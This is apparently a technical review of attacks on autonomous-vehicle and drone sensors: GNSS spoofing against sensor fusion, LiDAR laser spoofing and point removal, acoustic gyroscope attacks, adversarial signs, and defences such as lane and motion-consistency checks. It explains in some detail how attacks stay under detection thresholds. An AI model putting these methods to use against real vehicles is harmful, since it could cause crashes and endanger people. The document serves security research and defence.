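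The stricter gate can also reject correct measurements. Suppose the LiDAR software now reports the true position to the uncertain filter, with a typical error of 5 centimetres. The filter's estimate is 0.24 metres off, but its variance has fallen to 0.008 m², so the test value is 5.5 and the filter rejects the true position. With a three-sigma gate, the filter would accept it and remove about three quarters of the error, but would also accept larger false offsets.

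### Why fusion usually resists false satellite positions

Shen and colleagues first looked for the largest error that an attacker who controlled the GNSS position could cause in the position estimate from Baidu Apollo's filter. Apollo receives one satellite position and five LiDAR positions a second, and Baidu had measured its accuracy at about 5 centimetres. The team replayed a four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, California. For each of ten successive satellite positions, they tried offsets of up to 10 metres and kept the one that moved the estimate farthest.

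A car has to be about 0.9 metres out of place to leave a local road, and 2.4 metres to enter the oncoming lane. Even the most effective offsets did not move the estimate by 0.9 metres in 76% of the ten-second periods tested. The gate kept the first false shift small, and the LiDAR positions corrected most of it before the next satellite position arrived. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres.

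In 14% of the periods on the real drive, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The filter had begun to reject the correct LiDAR positions as outliers, which Shen and colleagues call the take-over effect. This occurred mainly when the filter was already uncertain (odds ratio 21) or the LiDAR software reported low confidence in its result (odds ratio 12). Both odds ratios are based on periods from one short drive.

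### FusionRipper

An attacker outside the car can't read the filter's uncertainty, so in FusionRipper, an attack that Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker infers it from how the car moves. The controller steers to keep the estimated position in the middle of the lane, so a false shift to the right makes the real car move left. The attacker follows the car, applies a small constant offset and waits. Most of the time, the car hardly reacts. When it drifts noticeably, the filter is probably giving GNSS a high weight, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset.

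The tests used the Sunnyvale drive and five drives from a South Korean dataset, two of them on motorways. When the attack could last up to two minutes, it moved the position estimate far enough for the car to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and far enough for it to enter the oncoming lane in over 91%. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average. On the Sunnyvale drive, the small constant offset alone moved the estimate far enough for the car to leave the road in 14% of attempts, the growing offset alone in 10%, and random offsets in 4%.

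These success rates are for the attack settings that the team found afterwards to be best for each drive. When the team chose the settings on four of the Korean drives and tested them on the fifth, the average rates fell to 84% and 81%. These rates are still high, and they are a better estimate of what an attacker could expect.

The Korean data had no suitable map for Apollo's LiDAR software, so the researchers gave the filter the true position instead of a LiDAR estimate. Errors in the LiDAR position therefore can't explain the attack's success on those drives. The researchers also chose drives on which the filter was confident. The filter's average variance ranged from 0.0027 to 33 across the 20 usable Korean drives, so the same software can be far more vulnerable on one road than on another.

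FusionRipper also succeeded in every attempt against two other filters, one of them written for drones. This adds little evidence about cars, because those filters' position estimates were wrong by more than a metre without any attack, and even random offsets caused enough error to take a vehicle off the road over 95% of the time.

In all these tests, the team wrote false positions into recorded data. They assumed that the counterfeit signals had already captured the receiver and that the attacker could track the car to within centimetres. When the error in the false positions was three times what they expected, the success rates on the Sunnyvale drive were still 84% and 74%. The original rates changed only slightly when the team calculated how the car would have steered. In two simulator runs with the complete Apollo software, the car hit a road barrier and a stop sign, but the team did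 not attack a real car.

### Checking the estimate against the lane

Shen and colleagues discuss three kinds of defence. Better detection or authentication of satellite signals would stop the attack earlier, except where relaying the signals still works. More accurate LiDAR positioning would leave fewer periods of uncertainty, but they did not expect it soon. The most practical option was to check the estimated position against lane markings detected by a camera. Apollo did not do this at the time.

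Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built such a check, called LD³. It compares the car's distance from the lane centre according to the filter, D_filter, with the distance according to the camera, D_camera, and adds up the differences:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |D_filter − D_camera| − b)

The allowance b covers ordinary errors, and LD³ raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold. If b is 0.2 metres, a lasting disagreement of 0.1 metres never triggers an alarm, while one of 0.5 metres adds 0.3 to S with each measurement. At 20 measurements a second, S reaches 6 after one second.

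In simulations based on four recorded drives, LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks before the car would have touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. But the car in the recordings had stayed in its lane, so the team had to calculate what its camera would have recorded during an attack. They also left out places without lane markings, such as junctions. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the attacker can't choose where the filter becomes uncertain. Of 1,813 attack starting points in the two studies, only 15 led to a successful attack in a place without lane markings.

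After an alarm, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and tries to stop in its lane. At 26 metres per second, stopping takes about 85 metres, and the car still needs a position estimate over that distance. LD³ therefore merges the position estimates from the camera and the filter, but gives less weight to whichever has recently placed the car farther from the lane centre. In an ordinary Kalman filter, by contrast, a falsified source can keep its high weight as long as its reported uncertainty is low.

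The team also tested an attacker who knew about LD³ and tried to stay below its threshold. The check kept the car's deviation too small for the attacker to succeed. The team did not consider simultaneous attacks on the camera and the position estimate. Stopping in a motorway lane is also risky.

### Corrupting the LiDAR position

In FusionRipper, the LiDAR data are correct, but the filter gives them too little weight. In a 2022 survey, Xu and colleagues identified falsifying a vehicle's position through its LiDAR or camera as a threat that needed new attack methods. LiDAR software finds the vehicle's position by scan matching, which shifts and rotates a scan until it fits a map or earlier scans as closely as possible. A common method minimises the sum of the squared distances between matching points.

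As a simplified example, suppose that 70 genuine points fit best without any shift and 30 false points fit best with a shift of 1 metre. The sum of squared errors is smallest at the average shift, 0.3 metres. The false points have the most influence where few genuine points oppose them. Points on a long, straight wall, for instance, determine a car's distance from the wall but provide little information about how far along it the car has driven.

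*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) predicts where a roadside laser would most disrupt position estimates. The method finds the direction in which a lidar scan constrains the position least, then scores each point in the scan by how much it helps fix the position in that direction. A place is vulnerable if most of the high-scoring points lie within the 80 degrees that one laser can falsify. Open areas with a single building therefore tend to be more vulnerable than streets with buildings on all sides.

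In simulations, two of the three positioning programs tested had average errors below 0.5 metres except in the most vulnerable places, where the averages rose to between 2 and 4 metres. The third, KISS-ICP, was wrong by 7.7 metres even in moderately vulnerable places when the attacker injected a false wall.

The team then attacked a ground vehicle outdoors with a laser that could track it from up to 50 metres away. The table shows the resulting errors in the vehicle's estimated path.

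| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injecting a wall | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

Nagata and colleagues report an error of at least 4.2 metres for all three programs, but only for removal attacks. Injection attacks worked less well than in the simulations, probably because the equipment could fill only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 rows.

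The vehicle was also easier to mislead than a typical self-driving car. It estimated its position using only LiDAR, without satellite or inertial data, and the team limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks. The attacker has to know the route in advance, as they could with a bus. These results show that a laser can falsify the position a moving vehicle estimates from LiDAR, but a filter that combined LiDAR with other sensors might have rejected errors of several metres.

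### A false wall that moves

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tested whether detailed surroundings protect a vehicle. It changed the false wall in two ways. The earlier wall curved around the sensor, so its points pulled the position estimate in many directions and the pulls partly cancelled out. The new wall is flat or has a single corner, so the pulls add up. It also moves towards or away from the vehicle, which gives the matching software a new false shift in every scan.

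Scan matching ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, which limits how fast the wall can move. If the distance limit is 1 metre and the LiDAR makes ten scans a second, a wall faster than 10 metres per second no longer matches its previous position. The largest error in the simulations occurred at 9.8 metres per second with this limit, and at 4.9 metres per second with a limit of half a metre. The attack therefore depends on staying just within the software's test for implausible data, as FusionRipper does with the Kalman filter's gate.

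Simulated attacks from 100 places along each of three recorded routes counted as successful if they caused a position error of at least 3 metres. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the older static wall. In a real indoor test, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. Each set of 100 trials in that test ran the software on the same recording with different random starting values, so the rate measures how reliably the software fails on that recording, not how often a new attack would work.

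Two of the three programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, merge LiDAR with inertial data. This did not prevent the errors, although *SLAMSpoof* had suggested it as a defence. Inertial sensors measure motion, not position, so such programs still rely on the LiDAR to correct errors that build up over time.

Both attacks need a LiDAR with a known scan pattern, because the attacker has to choose where each false point appears. The indoor test used the old Velodyne VLP-16. Random timing or pulse fingerprints should make a precise moving wall much harder to create. Nagata and colleagues did not test the attack on a LiDAR with either protection. Random timing alone may not stop the removal attack in *SLAMSpoof*.

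### Inertial sensors as a temporary check

The defence in *D-SLAMSpoof*, called ISD-SLAM, keeps the same inertial data separate from the LiDAR scans. It calculates the direction and speed of travel once from the LiDAR positions and once from the inertial data, then raises an alarm if a weighted sum of the differences is too large. During an attack, it discards the LiDAR position and continues from the last trusted one using inertial data alone. Afterwards, it restarts the LiDAR software and joins the two parts of the route.

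In two simulated tests, ISD-SLAM detected 97% of the spoofing errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It also prevented sudden jumps in position. However, Nagata and colleagues found it difficult to choose weights for an unfamiliar route, and they did not test an attack designed to evade the check. A false drift of 0.1 metres per second might look like an ordinary speed error, but it adds up to 3 metres in 30 seconds.

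Motion sensors can replace a position for only a short time because their errors accumulate. An accelerometer with a constant error a gives a speed that is wrong by a·t after t seconds, and a position that is wrong by

½ · a · t²

A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, puts the position estimate off by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after 60. On a local road, a car touches a lane line when it is about 0.3 metres off centre, and the position error reaches that distance in less than 8 seconds. Wheel sensors slow the growth of errors along the road but have little effect on sideways errors.

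The same error can hide a false drift in the satellite positions. To move 0.9 metres sideways in 15 seconds, a car needs an average acceleration of 0.008 metres per second squared, which is less than the accelerometer's error in this example. A Kalman filter often estimates that error from the satellite positions and subtracts it. This helps in normal driving, but during an attack the filter may treat the false drift as accelerometer error and correct the accelerometer reading instead of the satellite position.

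Small errors also limited a check that was designed for drones and predicts motion from the control commands. When Shen and colleagues adapted it to cars for their 2023 study, it did little better than random guessing, because cars are hard to model on curves and at high speed, and a deviation of less than half a metre can be dangerous.

Newer methods track how disagreement between sensors develops over time. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the distance travelled according to GNSS with the distance from the car's own motion data. A neural network checks for a growing mismatch, even when each satellite position is plausible on its own. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that an attacker can avoid these numerical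 checks by keeping the false route consistent with the vehicle's real motion and the road network. A camera could still help by showing that the surroundings do not match the supposed position.

### What another position source adds

If a car estimates its position with GNSS and LiDAR, a lane camera adds the third measurement needed to identify a single false source, but only for the position across the road. The camera can measure little along the road apart from stop lines, so an attacker who shifts the position estimate forwards or backwards faces fewer checks. Such a shift is less likely to take the car off the road, but it could give the car the wrong distance to a junction or stop line.

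The protection these sources provide also changes while the car is driving. Apollo's filter had the same sensors in the 14% of periods when GNSS took over as in the 76% when the attacker could not move the car off the road, but it weighted them differently. A designer could therefore gain more from limiting GNSS's influence in uncertain periods than from adding another source that the filter may reject. That limit would make the position estimate less accurate whenever GNSS is genuine and the LiDAR is wrong, for example after roadworks have made the map out of date.

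## Trials on moving cars and flying drones

An attack that works on recorded data may fail against a moving vehicle because the attacker has to keep the signal on a moving sensor, and the vehicle's software may discard a brief error before it affects braking. Researchers have attacked the LiDAR on a human-driven car at 60 km/h and on a software-controlled vehicle at 15 km/h or less, but no LiDAR trial has yet combined software control with normal driving speed. Attacks on flying drones have caused loss of control, but steering a drone precisely is much harder.

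### Following a car with a laser

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared published LiDAR attacks in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* and found that none before 2025 had been tested on a vehicle approaching at more than 5 km/h. Their trial used a straight, flat private road. The laser stood at the roadside, with a pedestrian 10 metres in front of it and 2 metres outside the lane. A human-driven car with a LiDAR on its roof approached from 110 metres away, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

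The first difficulty was finding the sensor. With an ordinary camera, the team could locate a LiDAR only from a few metres away, because beyond that it was too small in the image. An infrared camera could detect the laser light that the LiDAR emits in normal operation from more than 100 metres away.

The car's speed made no clear difference to the success rate, probably in part because the car was driving almost straight towards the laser. If the laser was 4 metres to the side of the sensor's path, it had to turn by only about 4 degrees per second to follow a car 30 metres away at 60 km/h. The laser would have to turn much faster to track a car crossing in front of it at close range. The system also aimed only from side to side and relied on knowing the height of the LiDAR, so the attack would be harder on a bumpy or winding road.

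The table shows how often the software failed to detect the pedestrian with and without high-frequency removal, a jamming attack that floods a LiDAR with pulses. The rates under attack are for 60 km/h. The Livox Horizon randomises its timing. The Hesai AT128 marks its pulses, so the team used an adaptive version of the attack against it. The team also used a different object detector with each LiDAR.

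| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: missed under attack | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: missed under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
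| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, not counting reaction time, so the attack on the Horizon usually hid the pedestrian until it was too late to stop. A car that first detected a pedestrian at 15 metres and braked immediately would still be travelling at about 30 km/h when it reached them.

These percentages come from few scans. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so at ten scans a second the four runs provide only about 24 scans for each row. A rate of 96% would mean that the detector found the pedestrian in one of the 24 scans. The rates at the other speeds were similar, so the overall result is more reliable than any single figure.

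### Pulse fingerprints at driving speed

Firing attack pulses at a higher rate makes them more likely to match a LiDAR's pulse fingerprint by chance, but it also overheats the laser, leaving it too weak to mask the true echo. The adaptive attack therefore fires the laser only while the LiDAR scans the part of the scene the attacker wants to hide, and lets it cool for the rest of each rotation.

In stationary indoor tests, the ordinary attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted LiDARs, the AT128 and the XT32. Across a sector 20 degrees wide, the adaptive attack removed 100% of the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's. Widening the sector to 60 degrees lowered these rates to 90% and 38%, because the laser had less time to cool. Outdoors, the attack hid a parked car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. A third model, the Livox Mid-360, had such a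 simple fingerprint that the ordinary attack was enough.

The result at driving speed is weaker than these figures suggest. Beyond 30 metres, the adaptive attack clearly increased the number of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian. Between 20 and 30 metres, it made no measurable difference, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time anyway. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at this distance mainly to the difficulty of picking up the LiDAR's light in every scan, which the attacker must do to time the attack. They expect better equipment or prediction to solve this problem.

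A timing-only fingerprint can therefore fail to protect a moving car, but the trial did not show that the attack would have caused a collision. A car that detected the pedestrian at 30 metres could still stop in time if it reacted within 0.6 seconds. Fingerprints also force the attacker to detect and follow the LiDAR's scan, which the ordinary attack does not require.

*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) continues the same group's work and also covers detection. According to Nonaka and colleagues, their detector looks for the attack's frequency pattern in the LiDAR's raw timing data. Detecting the attack does not restore the lost points, so the vehicle still needs a way to respond.

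### Two tests with software at the wheel

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small autonomous vehicle driven by Autoware. The vehicle had a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older LiDAR with a predictable firing pattern, and software that groups neighbouring points into obstacles.

In the removal test, an inflatable car the size of an SUV stood in the vehicle's path. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of it. Under attack, the vehicle failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 km/h when the team placed a false wall in front of it. The vehicle stopped and did not move while the attack continued.

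These tests link a false measurement to a physical result. However, Sato and colleagues report no success rate over repeated runs, and they chose the low speeds to suit their test site. They also injected fake walls at 60 km/h, averaging about 1,000 false points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away. They consider hard braking inevitable in that situation, but these runs could not show it because no software was controlling the car.

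A commercial robotaxi might react differently because, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge, companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. The researchers informed manufacturers of the attack before publication.

### Why a false detection need not cause a crash

In their survey of attacks on cars and drones, Zhang and colleagues describe the conditions a sensor error must meet to affect the brakes. First, the error must persist, because the tracker can ignore an object that appears only once and keep tracking one that briefly disappears.

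Tracking makes it easier to add a false car than to hide a real one. Once a false car has appeared often enough to start a track, the tracker fills the gaps, so an attack that works in only some frames can have a continuous effect. An attack that hides a real car has to prevent nearly every detection. If the tracker drops an object after five missed frames in a row, an attack that hides the car in 75% of frames, independently of one another, has only a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of hiding it for any given five consecutive frames, and each detection restarts the count.

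The effect of a false obstacle also depends on its distance. A car at 50 km/h can stop for one 60 metres ahead by braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. If the obstacle is 15 metres ahead, the car must brake four times as hard. But Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to create a false object within 5 metres against modern LiDARs and robust detectors.

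They suggest that an attacker could instead create a moving object farther away. The prediction software may then calculate that the object will cross the vehicle's path, causing the planner to brake for a seemingly imminent collision. The attacker has to keep the false movement consistent from frame to frame. In one earlier study, misleading the prediction for six frames was much harder than for one.

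Complete driving systems also have ways of tolerating errors that laboratory versions often lack. Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects before predicting their movement, and it may not predict the movement of an object that is too slow. Researchers had attacked a neural network that Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore succeed against the network alone but have no effect on the complete Apollo system.

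Small errors can also cause larger ones later in the driving software. In a demonstration on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues changed an object's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated it as a new object and discarded the car's history, so the prediction software temporarily had no forecast for this nearby vehicle. In another scene, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position made an approaching car seem about to accelerate towards it. Both are single examples without success rates, and neither was tested on a moving vehicle.

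The survey's diagrams of how errors spread are expert judgements. Fifteen researchers in the field checked some of them, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% were satisfied with how they represented uncertainty. The diagrams are useful for finding the conditions an attack has to meet, but they cannot give the probability of a crash.

### Traffic signs that the car remembers

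Researchers had mostly tested adversarial stickers and posters for traffic signs on academic models, but a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025 tested them on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, according to Security Boulevard, but the results did not carry over to the other systems.

One important reason was "spatial memorization", in which a system remembers a sign after detecting it, so the sign stays on the driver's display even if the camera later fails to recognise it. To hide a stop sign, the attacker therefore has to fool the detector in every frame from the moment the sign becomes visible. If an attack works in 95% of frames and the sign is in view for 30 frames, the chance of hiding it throughout is about 21% (0.95³⁰), assuming the frames are independent.

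The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there. An attack that works in only 10% of frames has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 frames, and the car may then store the false sign. Requiring several detections before accepting a sign would reduce this risk, but would also delay the recognition of real signs.

The average success rate per frame, which most laboratory studies report, therefore poorly predicts the result on the road. The researchers proposed new measures that account for the memory, and some of their findings contradict earlier academic claims.

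### Capturing a drone with false satellite signals

A drone that holds its position by satellite corrects any apparent movement. Suppose it should hover at a height h, and an attacker adds an error e to its measured height. The controller keeps the measured height at h, so the true height becomes

z = h − e

If e grows by 2 metres per second, the drone appears to climb, so it descends at 2 metres per second to compensate. The same applies to sideways movement.

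In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) describe a field test at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They took over the satellite receiver of a small hovering helicopter from several hundred metres away. False signals made the helicopter appear to climb, so its controller sent it down towards the ground. They consider a drone captured when the attacker can eventually control its estimates of its own position and speed.

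Kerns and colleagues describe the control they achieved as rudimentary. To guide a drone to a chosen place, an attacker also has to know where it really is and what route it is trying to follow, because its movements depend on both. They used simulations to explore how an attacker might do this without triggering an alarm. The field test is strong evidence that false satellite signals can bring down a drone of that type, but it provides little evidence about drones with cameras or receivers that check several antennas.

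An attacker has less direct control over a road vehicle, because a human driver or other sensors keep it in its lane. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that gradually shifts the vehicle's satellite-derived position, so that the navigation system directs the vehicle to the wrong destination. The attack can work from about 40 metres away.

### Sound can disrupt flight but hardly steers it

The sound attack by Son and colleagues brought down one drone in every trial and left another flying normally, but it steered neither.

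Steering requires control over the timing as well as the strength of the false vibration. Tu and colleagues express the victim's response as

Y(t) = G(X(t) + p(t))

where X is the true motion, p is the false signal inside the sensor, G is the victim's control system, and Y is the resulting action. An attacker outside the vehicle can't measure p, which depends on the sensor's circuits and clock. Their attack on a self-balancing scooter therefore relied on the observable effects of Y.

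A drone is harder to follow than a scooter because it moves in three dimensions and may be gone within seconds. The sound also weakens with distance, and the drone's own propellers create noise and vibration. Sound can plausibly disturb a vulnerable drone at close range, but there is much less evidence that it can guide one.

### Comparing the vehicle's motion with its commands

The controller knows what it told the motors to do, and that information does not come from the sensors. A motion model can use it to predict the next measurement:

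x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t),  ŷ(t) = C x̂(t)

Here x̂ is the estimated state of the vehicle, u contains the motor commands, and ŷ is the predicted measurement. The matrices A, B and C describe how the vehicle moves and what its sensors measure. If a drone's motors have all run at the same speed and its gyroscope suddenly reports a fast rotation, either the gyroscope is wrong or something has hit the drone.

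Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, called such relationships control invariants. They derived invariants for eleven vehicles, including four- and six-rotor drones and ground rovers, and built a check into the control software. The check adds up the differences between the predicted measurement ŷ and the actual measurement over a fixed period and raises an alarm if the total is too large. It detected attacks on sensors, motor signals and control parameters with little additional computation.

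An attacker who knows the period and the threshold can keep the error in each period just below the threshold. Suppose the check compares speeds over 2 seconds and allows a total difference of 1 metre. An error of slightly less than 0.5 metres per second would never trigger an alarm but would move the vehicle almost 30 metres in a minute.

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) addressed this weakness in *SAVIOR*. Their model describes the vehicle's nonlinear physics more accurately, and their test keeps a running sum of the errors instead of starting again after each period. LD³, the lane check for cars, uses the same kind of sum. If each error counts only above an allowance b, and the alarm threshold is T, a constant error r triggers an alarm after

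t = T / (r − b)

With b at 0.1 metres per second and T at 1 metre, an error of 0.5 metres per second triggers an alarm after 2.5 seconds. An error of 0.1 metres per second never triggers one, but it moves the vehicle only 6 metres in a minute.

Allowing less deviation from the model would limit the attacker further, but wind, a heavy load or a worn propeller also make a drone deviate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences in the control software work best against large or lasting deviations and are less suited to subtle ones.

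A one-second delay in detecting a false sensor reading can be too long for a drone. If a false gyroscope reading makes the drone rotate at 20 degrees per second, it tilts by 10 degrees in half a second and 40 degrees in two seconds. At 40 degrees, the same thrust provides about 23% less lift, and the drone begins to fall while accelerating sideways. A check on a gyroscope therefore has to be much faster than a check on a satellite position.

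### Flying on with reconstructed data

After an alarm, the software can replace the suspect measurement with the model's prediction. This gives the drone some time, but the prediction gets less accurate every second because no measurement corrects it.

*Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents UnRocker, a method for recovering from sound attacks. It uses a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct a clean signal from a corrupted one. The network estimates the drone's true motion from the disturbed inertial data, and the flight controller uses this estimate to keep the drone in the air.

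The network can recover the true motion only if the corrupted data still contain enough information about it. If the sound produces a constant false rotation, another sensor or the motion model has to provide the missing information. The network also has to generalise to sounds and manoeuvres that were not in its training data, and an adaptive attacker would look for the ones it handles worst.

### How many false alarms a vehicle can afford

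A detector with one false alarm in 10,000 frames seems very accurate. At ten frames a second, however, it checks 36,000 frames an hour and raises

36,000 / 10,000 = 3.6

false alarms an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have 36,000 a day. The same rate on a drone's inertial data, which the flight controller processes about 400 times a second, would produce 144 false alarms an hour.

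Real attacks are probably so rare that almost every alarm would be false. If a car were attacked once in 100,000 hours of driving (an invented figure), the detector would raise 360,000 false alarms for each real attack. To raise only one false alarm in 10,000 hours, it could wrongly flag only one frame in 360 million.

Requiring several alarms in a row helps a great deal if the errors are independent. The chance of an error in three given consecutive frames is then one in a trillion, and confirmation adds only 0.2 seconds. But the causes of false alarms, such as heavy rain, low sun or a poorly calibrated sensor, usually last for many frames. A few hours of recorded driving can't establish how often these longer-lasting false alarms occur. Even if a ten-hour test produced none, the true average could still be one every four hours.

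The response to an alarm therefore has to be safe and mild enough to repeat. A car could first slow down slightly and take more measurements, then stop only if the conflict continues. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so even a mild response greatly increases the margin for error. Sato and colleagues expect high-frequency removal to be easy to detect because its pattern is so disordered, so a firmer response to that attack is reasonable.

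### When the attacker wants the vehicle to stop

An attacker may want to make a car stop, even though stopping is normally the safest response to uncertainty. A stationary car can block a junction, expose its passengers to robbery or cause a collision from behind. Sato and colleagues also mention attackers who want to damage the reputation of an autonomous driving service.

Detecting the attack does not solve this problem if the car stops whenever the alarm goes off, because an attacker who can't fake a convincing wall could trigger the detector instead. Ignoring the alarm would be worse if a real obstacle is there. The car could creep forward while it checks the space with other sensors, or ask a remote operator to look at the camera images. Either would limit how long an attacker could hold the car in place, though the operator would need a reliable connection and an unaffected camera.

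The choice is harder on a motorway. Braking gently and moving to the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car must know its position accurately and have a clear view to the side. A second LiDAR may not provide this view. According to Sato and colleagues, manufacturers avoid pointing several LiDARs at the same area because they interfere with each other, so one laser may be enough to blind the only LiDAR that covers it.

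Drones have fewer alternatives than cars when a sensor fails, because they need continuous thrust and correct inertial data to stay upright. A drone that loses lift at 20 metres hits the ground in about 2 seconds. A drone's remaining options depend on which sensor has failed.

| Lost measurement | What the drone can still do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Hold its place with a camera, or descend while staying level | Drifting with the wind |
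| Camera or LiDAR | Hover or return by satellite | Hitting an obstacle |
| Gyroscope | Use a second, unaffected gyroscope or a brief reconstruction | Losing control within seconds |

Landing is not always safe either. During a 30-second descent from 60 metres at 2 metres per second, a wind of 5 metres per second could carry a drone without a position measurement up to 150 metres, perhaps onto a road. An emergency landing also helps an attacker who wants to steal the drone or its cargo. A drone with a false position can't avoid this by returning to its starting point, because it would fly the wrong way.

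### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 governs the cybersecurity of cars, vans, lorries and buses in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cyber risks. They must assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them and test whether the measures work. They must also monitor attacks on vehicles in use and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

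An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. One is a false message from a sender impersonating a genuine one, such as a false satellite navigation message. To counter this, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. Another threat is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor.

The annex does not mention lasers aimed at a LiDAR or sound aimed at a gyroscope, but manufacturers must still consider them because the assessment must include any other relevant risk. The regulation does not set a distance or speed at which a vehicle must withstand such an attack, or a limit on false alarms. An authenticity check can also be formally correct and still insufficient, because a satellite message remains authentic when an attacker relays it.

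The regulation leaves the choice of a safe response largely to the manufacturer and the approval authority. It does not apply to drones, which must meet aviation rules.

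## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Interference with satellite navigation occurs daily around several conflict zones, and analysts can count it using records from aircraft and ships. These records are good evidence of how often receivers lose or misreport their position, but much weaker evidence of who sent the signal, what the sender wanted and how many attempts failed.

### Counting interference from aircraft

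Airliners continuously broadcast their position, along with a number from 0 to 11 that indicates how accurately they know it. A value of 11 means within 7.5 metres, while 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles, or 37 kilometres. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses 7 as the boundary between good and bad. For each region of airspace, it calculates

exposure = aircraft with a bad value / all aircraft that day

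and averages the result over 7 and 30 days. An aircraft counts only if it broadcast good values for long enough earlier in the flight, and several aircraft in the same area must have the problem. These rules help to exclude faulty receivers.

This ratio detects jamming better than spoofing, because a receiver that accepts a counterfeit signal may keep broadcasting a high value. To find spoofing, EASA looks for physically impossible speeds, such as the 18,000 km/h implied by a position that jumps 50 kilometres in 10 seconds. A gradual takeover would not produce such a jump.

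For the 30 days to 25 November 2026, EASA listed 49 affected regions and marked ten for spoofing. Ankara, Yangon and Lahore ranked highest. Around the Baltic, Warsaw ranked 9th, Tallinn 13th, Helsinki 17th, Vilnius 19th and Riga 26th. Of these five, only Tallinn was marked for spoofing. In the Middle East, Jeddah ranked 6th, Baghdad 10th and Tehran 20th.

Airlines' own data indicate a steep rise in GPS interference. According to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025), the International Air Transport Association (IATA) estimated 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Reports of jamming submitted to IATA rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose by 193% (Engineering News, *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ gave the same two percentages as a rise in "incidents"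 and an "overall increase", although they measure the number of reports.

Incident reports are also less complete than the aircraft broadcasts. Under EASA's guidance, airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, but they should report all spoofing. Reports from airlines that follow this guidance will overstate how common spoofing is relative to jamming.

### How far a transmitter reaches

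On 26 May 2026, the deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator said that Russia had 36 antennas sending false signals from Kaliningrad, up from 3 in early 2025. The antennas have a range of up to 450 kilometres, according to Lithuanian analyses reported by the Polish news site OKO.press.

That range applies to high-flying aircraft. GNSS signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits how far a transmitter at height h₁ can reach a receiver at height h₂. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the limit is roughly

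d = 4.1 · (√h₁ + √h₂)

A transmitter on a 30-metre mast can reach an airliner flying at 10,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, a drone flying at 100 metres from 63 kilometres, and a car from less than 30 kilometres. A map based on airliners therefore greatly exaggerates the area in which cars would receive the same signal.

The Finnish Coast Guard said in May 2026 that GPS jamming had spread west to the Åland Islands and affected ships far more than small boats, whose receivers are lower (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *Finland warns of increased GPS jamming in Baltic waters, blames Russia*). Near the ground, covering a large area takes many transmitters. The Estonian engineer Ivo Müürsepp describes a suspected network of small jammers in Russian mobile phone masts, each with a range of about 25 kilometres (ERR News, *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation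 reliability*).

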